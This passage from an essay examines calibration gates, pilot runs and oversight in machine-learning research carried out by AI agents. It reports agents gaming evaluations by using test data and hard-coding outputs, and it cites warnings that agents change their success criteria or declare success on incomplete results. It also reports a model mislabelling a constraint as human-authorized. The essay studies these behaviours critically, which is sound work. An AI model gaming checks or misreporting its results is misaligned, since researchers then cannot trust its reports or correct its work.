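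Under the rule, any run with a failed control was inconclusive, whether its measurements agreed with the prediction or contradicted it. The agents kept this verdict and changed how they collected the data. One pilot failed and a second passed, so they started a new six-hour run with the same accuracy criteria. That run met all the criteria and passed the controls. The measured contrast between the four responses was 40.0. The prediction was 39.7, and two rival methods predicted zero.

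The rule required two more pilots and another six hours of measurement, and the new run supported the conclusion that the first had seemed to support. The extra work was still reasonable, since the agents couldn't have known beforehand that the conclusion would hold. They repeated the experiment because the controls had failed, not because the result was unfavourable, so the extra attempt didn't favour their theory.

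#### A judge that agrees with people

An LLM judge can agree well with human scorers and still measure something that doesn't matter to users. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, an engineering post from May 2026, uses "verification" for checking that an output meets a quality standard and "validation" for the later experiment that shows whether real users respond as expected. The post recommends running the judge on the experiment's data afterwards. If the judge scored a version higher but that version didn't help users, the judge was measuring the wrong thing.

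Spotify reports that its teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent harm to secondary measures such as crash rates and session length, and that no earlier evaluation had flagged these problems. This figure isn't the error rate of Spotify's judges, because Spotify doesn't say how many of the experiments used one, and changes that a judge rejected may never have launched. In research without users, too, a pass on a judge's calibration set shows that the judge can reproduce certain human scores. To learn whether those scores matter, a team needs an outside outcome, such as whether developers kept an agent's code.

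### What a report should contain

The word "passed" tells a reader very little about a gate. To judge it, a reader needs the following information.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Rule | What the team measured, on how many rollouts, the limits, and the action that followed each result |
| Date fixed | When the team fixed the rule and which data it had already seen |
| Readings | The value of every check in every arm, even if all of them passed |
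| Attempts | Every run of the gate, including failures |
| Repairs | What changed after each failure, and whether the team had seen any sign of the effect |
| Models covered | Which models, prompts and software versions went through the gate |
| Studies stopped | Which arms or experiments ended, why, and at what cost |

The date on a set of rules means little unless readers also know what the team knew when it wrote them. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the researchers recorded the rules for one series of tests 18 seconds before the main run started, and the run's log identifies that version of the rules. They also disclose that they wrote the rules for a previous series while it was running, but before they had read any samples.

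*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* makes this easier to check with a list of dated versions. For each plan or amendment, the list shows which runs the researchers had not yet seen. It also records that the gate cost $8.76, that one provider rejected a planned setting, and that a later amendment fixed faults found at the gate.

A pass can be weaker evidence that an instrument is reliable when it is allowed several attempts. Suppose half of all instruments fail on 5% of rollouts and the other half on 20%, and the gate allows up to three failures in 30 rollouts. The less reliable instruments make up about 12% of those that pass on a single try, but about 25% of those that pass within three tries without repairs.

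When teams report their work, they are most likely to leave out the stopped studies. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a study of how an assigned identity affects the code a language model writes, describes the failed versions that came before the published one. In one, the measures couldn't detect the behaviour under study. In another, the team ran six models instead of the planned two, even though calibration had shown that tasks were too easy or too hard. A proposed test of the software would have produced invented data that matched the expected result, and the analysis script would have treated them as real. Readers who know this history can check whether the final version fixed each fault. If teams publish only the studies that passed, nobody can estimate how often gates stop experiments or how many of those stops were mistakes.

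## Too few gates and too many

A team can waste money by starting a run without a basic check, but it can also spend weeks trying to pass checks that are unnecessary for its research question. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both mistakes. For about six months, senior researchers supervised AI agents on 26 projects in fields such as robotics, applied mathematics and machine learning. The agents planned and ran the experiments, and the researchers looked in several times a day and corrected plans they thought were wrong.

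Each of the 248 cases consists of an agent's original plan, the corrected plan, and the project's files from before the correction. Anyone judging a case has to choose the better plan without knowing what happened next. Grok 4.6, a language model from xAI, wrote up both plans in the same format using the full history of the project, so the corrected plans benefit from hindsight.

The cases don't show how often agents make these mistakes, because they leave out decisions that nobody corrected and Sun and colleagues filtered the rest. They had five models judge each case 24 times and kept the cases where each plan got at least a set share of the answers. They also kept four cases with lopsided answers, which they checked against the project's documents.

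### Runs that started too soon

Planning errors appear in 123 of the 248 cases, more than any other kind of error. The category includes both expensive runs that started before basic checks and experiments that were too small to answer the question, so the total isn't a count of missing gates. Sun and colleagues don't report how many cases are of each kind.

One project studied whether repeated passes through part of a language model improve its performance. The project needed test questions at several levels of difficulty for a 0.8-billion-parameter model. On three groups of coding questions, the model scored 0 out of 480. According to a project note, earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault, so the agent proposed rerunning the questions on a 2-billion-parameter model with the same scorer.

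The senior researcher told the agent to keep the small model and look for suitable questions. An audit then found that the scorer had never extracted the answers from the model's text. Regrading the stored outputs recovered 70 correct answers. Running a reference solution through the scorer might not have exposed this fault, because code with no surrounding text would probably have passed. The corrected plan adds a gate that halts the work whenever a whole group scores zero, which would have caught the fault.

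Repairing the scorer didn't fill the gaps in the question set. The model's average on the coding questions was now 15%, still below the project's lowest target accuracy of 25%. The agent may have been partly right that the questions were too hard, but nobody could have learned that from the earlier zeros.

In case 21, an agent planned a new series of measurements through a model provider's batch service. Its first plan started with 200 items in every cell (combination of conditions), although a bug had already forced the project to throw out one full-size wave. The corrected plan ran 20 items per cell first. This pilot costs a tenth as much as the full wave, so if false stops do little harm, it is worth running when it has more than a 10% chance of catching a fault that would ruin the wave. A chance above 10% seems likely for a new pipeline in a project that has already lost a wave.

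Some checks need only arithmetic. In a simulation of a ball resting on springs, an agent varied the springs' stiffness 32-fold, but the support's deflection stayed between about 212 and 222 mm. With an ordinary spring under a fixed load, the deflection would also have changed 32-fold. In all six runs, the springs had reached the limit of their travel. The agent proposed further simulations with fewer springs, while the researcher asked for a rough estimate of how many springs were holding the ball and a check of the travel limit.

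In another study, a pilot exposed cheating before the main run. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve published machine-learning models for science. In a pilot on 12 tasks, agents gamed the evaluation on five, for example by using test data to choose settings or by hard-coding the outputs. The researchers then moved the test data out of the agents' reach and had a separate agent audit each run. The audits flagged no runs in the main study. When tested on known cases of cheating from the pilot, auditors from three model families caught all of them. The main study covered four agents and 25 tasks, with eight GPUs for 12 hours per run. That comes to at least 9,600 GPU-hours, and the original set-up could have spoiled a large share of them.

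### Gates in front of the answer

Case 3 comes from a project to find out how a cloth simulator's settings should change with its resolution in space and time. A three-by-three grid of measurements would answer this directly. The agent planned to take these measurements only after predictions from the renormalization group, a physics method for working out how a system changes with scale, had beaten a simpler baseline under a statistical rule.

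This gate tested the theory instead of the instrument. If the predictions had failed, the project would have needed the grid even more, because the grid shows how the settings actually change. In a note of 2 August 2026, the senior researcher told the agent to start with five of the nine cells. The comparison with the baseline would still show how large the errors were, but the start of the measurements would no longer depend on it. A more useful gate would have tested whether the fitting method could recover the known settings of a simulated cloth.

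In another case from the cloth project, the gate might never have opened. The agent had fixed four of the simulator's six physical parameters at zero, and its ten best fits all landed in the same corner of the search range. It planned to search more finely and start the next stage once at least five fits fell away from the edges of the range. But fixing the four parameters at zero may have pushed the fits to the edge. The corrected plan freed all six parameters and kept a gate, which required the fits to stay off the edges and searches from different starting points to agree.

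In case 13, an agent training a controller by reinforcement learning planned three runs with different random seeds and a gate at 1,000 iterations, although the project's established procedure used 8,000. Such short training was already known to fail, so another failure couldn't have shown whether the cause was too little training or an unlucky seed. Under the rule for a single gate, the chance of a false stop was close to 100%. The three short runs would have used 3,000 iterations, more than a third of a full run, and provided almost no information. The corrected plan trained one seed for all 8,000 iterations. Success would mean that short training had probably been the problem, but a failure could still be due to the seed, so the plan added more seeds afterwards.

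A team can catch this mistake before building a gate by writing down the readings it expects from a sound instrument and from a faulty one. If the two readings are the same, the gate has no value.

### Effects that small runs miss

Some effects appear only after a pilot has ended. A pilot that gives a coding agent one bug at a time, for example, can't reveal failures caused by the agent's edits for earlier bugs. In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 chains of related bugs, 304 bugs in all. The agent started each bug either from code with correct fixes for all the earlier ones or from code with its own earlier edits. The average success rate per bug was 58.9% with correct fixes and 36.5% with the agent's own edits, and it was lower with the agent's own edits in all 21 combinations of model and set-up. In one chain, the agent's fix for an early bug also rewrote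 three unrelated files. A later bug involved two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed.

The success rate for whole chains fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%. This suggests that an agent's own edits do most of their damage after one of its fixes has failed.

A pilot with short tasks can still predict part of what happens in long ones. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, point out that an agent with an 80% chance of making each of four independent repairs will complete all four only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. The agent hasn't become worse at repairs, because longer tasks simply offer more chances to fail. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something else is wrong. They measure the shortfall as

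Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

which is ln(0.41/0.10) ≈ 1.41 here. The formula shows that there is a shortfall but doesn't explain it.

A team can therefore test the stages separately, calculate the expected success rate, and then run a few full-length rollouts. Ten rollouts will produce at most one success about 4% of the time if the predicted rate of 41% is right, and about 74% of the time if the true rate is 10%. Ten long rollouts take a lot of compute, but they can detect a large shortfall that hundreds of short ones would miss.

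Small training runs can also rank methods in the wrong order. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used over 400,000 GPU-hours to study how the pass rate of a model on maths problems rises during reinforcement learning. They fitted the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

where R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the point where the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. Some methods learn quickly but have a low ceiling.

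For example, suppose two methods start at zero and B is 1. One has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half of that after 1,000 GPU-hours. The other has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half of that after 3,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the faster method leads by 25% to 15%. The two draw level at 9,000, and by 16,000 the slower method leads by 51% to 47%. A gate that kept only the leader at 1,000 GPU-hours would have stopped the method with the higher ceiling.

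### The case for cheap experiments

Steinhardt warns that one failed attempt at an idea rules out little of it. That warning applies to the gates in case 3 of the cloth project and in the controller project. It doesn't count against the checks on the coding questions and the batch service, because a team that finds a broken scorer repairs it and continues with the same idea.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) defend even small experiments that judge ideas. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, they argue that small training runs mislead mainly because researchers don't tune them enough. They trained language models with randomly chosen hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the choices came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random choices therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good one for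 the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. Lourie and colleagues could accurately measure the regular relation between size and performance with 256 choices per model size, but couldn't see it with 4 or 16.

Lourie and colleagues then compared two designs for the transformer, the standard architecture of language models. The designs differ in where they place the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the model in a stable range. The field had taken nearly three years to settle on one of them. Lourie and colleagues reached the same conclusion with models of at most 134 million parameters, although one way of extrapolating their results implied that the other design would eventually perform better. Even with such small models, their experiment took as much compute as a handful of runs with a billion parameters.

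Researchers who compare training data face a similar problem. Wang, Wu and Lyu (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that small changes in hyperparameters can reverse which dataset looks better. Training small models at a lower learning rate made their rankings of datasets agree much better with those from large, fully tuned runs.

Khatri and colleagues also offer a partial remedy for misleading early results. For stable training methods, they could predict the rest of the training curve from its early part. But their largest prediction used 50,000 GPU-hours to forecast the result at 100,000, and they usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which fitted poorly. This can save half the cost of a huge run, but a team with a small budget can't use it as a cheap gate.

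A team also can't confirm from small runs alone that the results will hold in large ones. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* makes this point about models trained as stand-ins for larger ones, and concludes that researchers need some larger experiments to check.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) also cites a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

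### How well models choose

Sun and colleagues tested whether language models could recognize the corrected plans. Five models, given the project's files and set to medium reasoning effort, chose the corrected plan 39.2% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result at any setting was 63.5%, from GPT-6 Astra. Thirteen PhD students and postdocs who were new to the projects scored 73.4% with an AI assistant to explain the files.

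The gap between people and models is hard to interpret, because Sun and colleagues selected the cases using the models' answers but not people's. They also scored the senior researcher's correction as the right answer. Even so, models that often prefer an agent's original plan are poor reviewers of that agent's work.

This table shows the results for the cases above. Each count covers five models that each answered twice, once with the plans in each order, so the ten answers aren't independent.

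| Case | Corrected plan | Chosen with project files | Chosen without files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on springs | Check the springs first | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Cloth grid (case 3) | Start measuring without the gate | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Coding questions | Check the scorer first | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Controller training (case 13) | Run one seed at full length | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Batch service (case 21) | Run 20 items per cell first | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
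| Cloth fit | Free all six parameters | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Most answers in the batch case skipped a pilot that the project needed, while most in the controller case kept short runs that couldn't settle the question. Telling an agent to always start small would therefore help in the batch case but make the controller case worse.

The project files helped in some cases and hurt in others. Without them, seven of ten answers kept the gate in front of the cloth grid, perhaps because a statistical condition looks rigorous to someone who doesn't know what the project is for. Across all 248 cases, however, the models did better without the files (55.8%). The files contain the original agent's explanations, including its mistakes. In the coding questions case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 accepted the note that ruled out a scoring fault. When asked to reconsider, it questioned the note and chose the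 corrected plan, but when asked once more, it went back to the larger model.

### Gates in research run by agents

When agents plan the research, someone has to decide who sets the gates and who enforces them. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that few agents check whether an experiment could test its hypothesis at all, and that researchers have been slow to examine this.

Some newer systems do have gates. In *EviGraph* (2026), agents write down predictions for small pilots of competing ideas, and a language model compares the predictions with the results. If no pilot gives adequate evidence, the software blocks the full-scale run. The agents can revise the pilot while the budget lasts, so an idea isn't dropped after one failed pilot. But this gate depends on the effect measured in the pilot, so it will tend to favour pilots that did well by chance. *AutoRL* (2026), a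 system that improves reinforcement learning, tests the logic of each proposed change on ordinary processors. It then confirms that the approved change has taken effect in the main training process.

*Grounded autonomous research* (2026) describes a system for computational physics that limits the number of pilot cycles in advance. Such a limit keeps an agent from checking forever, but the agent may reach it before finding the fault.

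An agent shouldn't make the final decision on whether it has passed a gate. *FARS* (2026), a paper on an automated research system, warns that agents may change the criteria for success or declare success on incomplete results. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, gives an example of lenient self-checking in which an agent's baselines failed a required sanity check and, after many further experiments, the agent settled for documenting the failure. The surrounding software should therefore store the rule, compute the reading and block the main run if the check fails, and the agent should not be able to edit any of these.

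Such a lock can make a bad gate harder to remove. In the cloth fit, the agent had set four parameters to zero, but Claude Opus 5 later described this restriction as "human-authorized". An agent could just as easily mistake an old gate for a human instruction. Each gate should therefore have a record of who set it, which fault it guards against and when to review it. A person can then remove a gate that no longer has a purpose, as long as they do so before seeing results that depend on it.

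### Who pays and who gets the credit

The person who decides whether to build a gate often doesn't pay for the run it protects. In the invented example with a $40,000 main run, a gate that took three days to build still gained the team $2,200 on average. Suppose the lab pays for the compute and the researcher loses only time. The gate prevents a wasted run in 14% of projects, so building it saves the researcher time on average only if they would lose more than 21 days to a wasted run. If they would lose two weeks, they would do better to skip the gate, at the lab's expense. A lab can correct this by counting work on the gate as part of the project or by charging wasted runs to the project's own budget.

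The opposite incentive leads to too many gates. A reviewer who demands another check bears none of the delay, but may get the blame if a run fails. Reviewers would be less likely to demand unnecessary checks if they had to name the fault they expect each check to find.

Researchers also get little credit for stopping. The Research on Research Institute's *Can scientific productivity be optimized?* discusses a paper that uses hidden-action models, in which one party can see another's results but not their effort. The paper concludes that scientists seem unable or unwilling to create institutions that encourage scientific risk-taking. Effort is also hidden when a project is stopped, because an outsider can't easily tell whether the team stopped after careful work or did little work at all. A gate can help, since a dated rule and a failed reading are evidence that the team did the work and stopped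 for a reason.

Stopped studies probably also go unpublished for ordinary reasons. Writing one up takes time, the paper has no main result, and the study may have stopped because of an embarrassing bug. Steinhardt is sceptical about publishing negative results unless the researchers understand why the attempt failed. A short note that gives the reading that failed the gate, its cause and the money spent would meet that objection. Journals that accept Registered Reports could also agree in advance to publish such a note if the study stops at its gate.

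Utley's *Don't Eliminate Failure* describes a study of the life sciences led by the economist Pierre Azoulay. A funding programme that rewarded long-term success and encouraged experimentation produced more breakthroughs than the programme it was compared with. By one reading, it raised the chance of highly cited work by 96%. This suggests that tolerating failure can help research, which is a reason to be careful with gates that stop ideas early. The finding is not relevant to whether a grader should be tested before it is used.

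No one appears to have directly compared research programmes with and without calibration gates, and doing so would be expensive. In the invented example, 20% of projects without a gate waste their main run, compared with 6% of projects with one. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 87 projects in each group.
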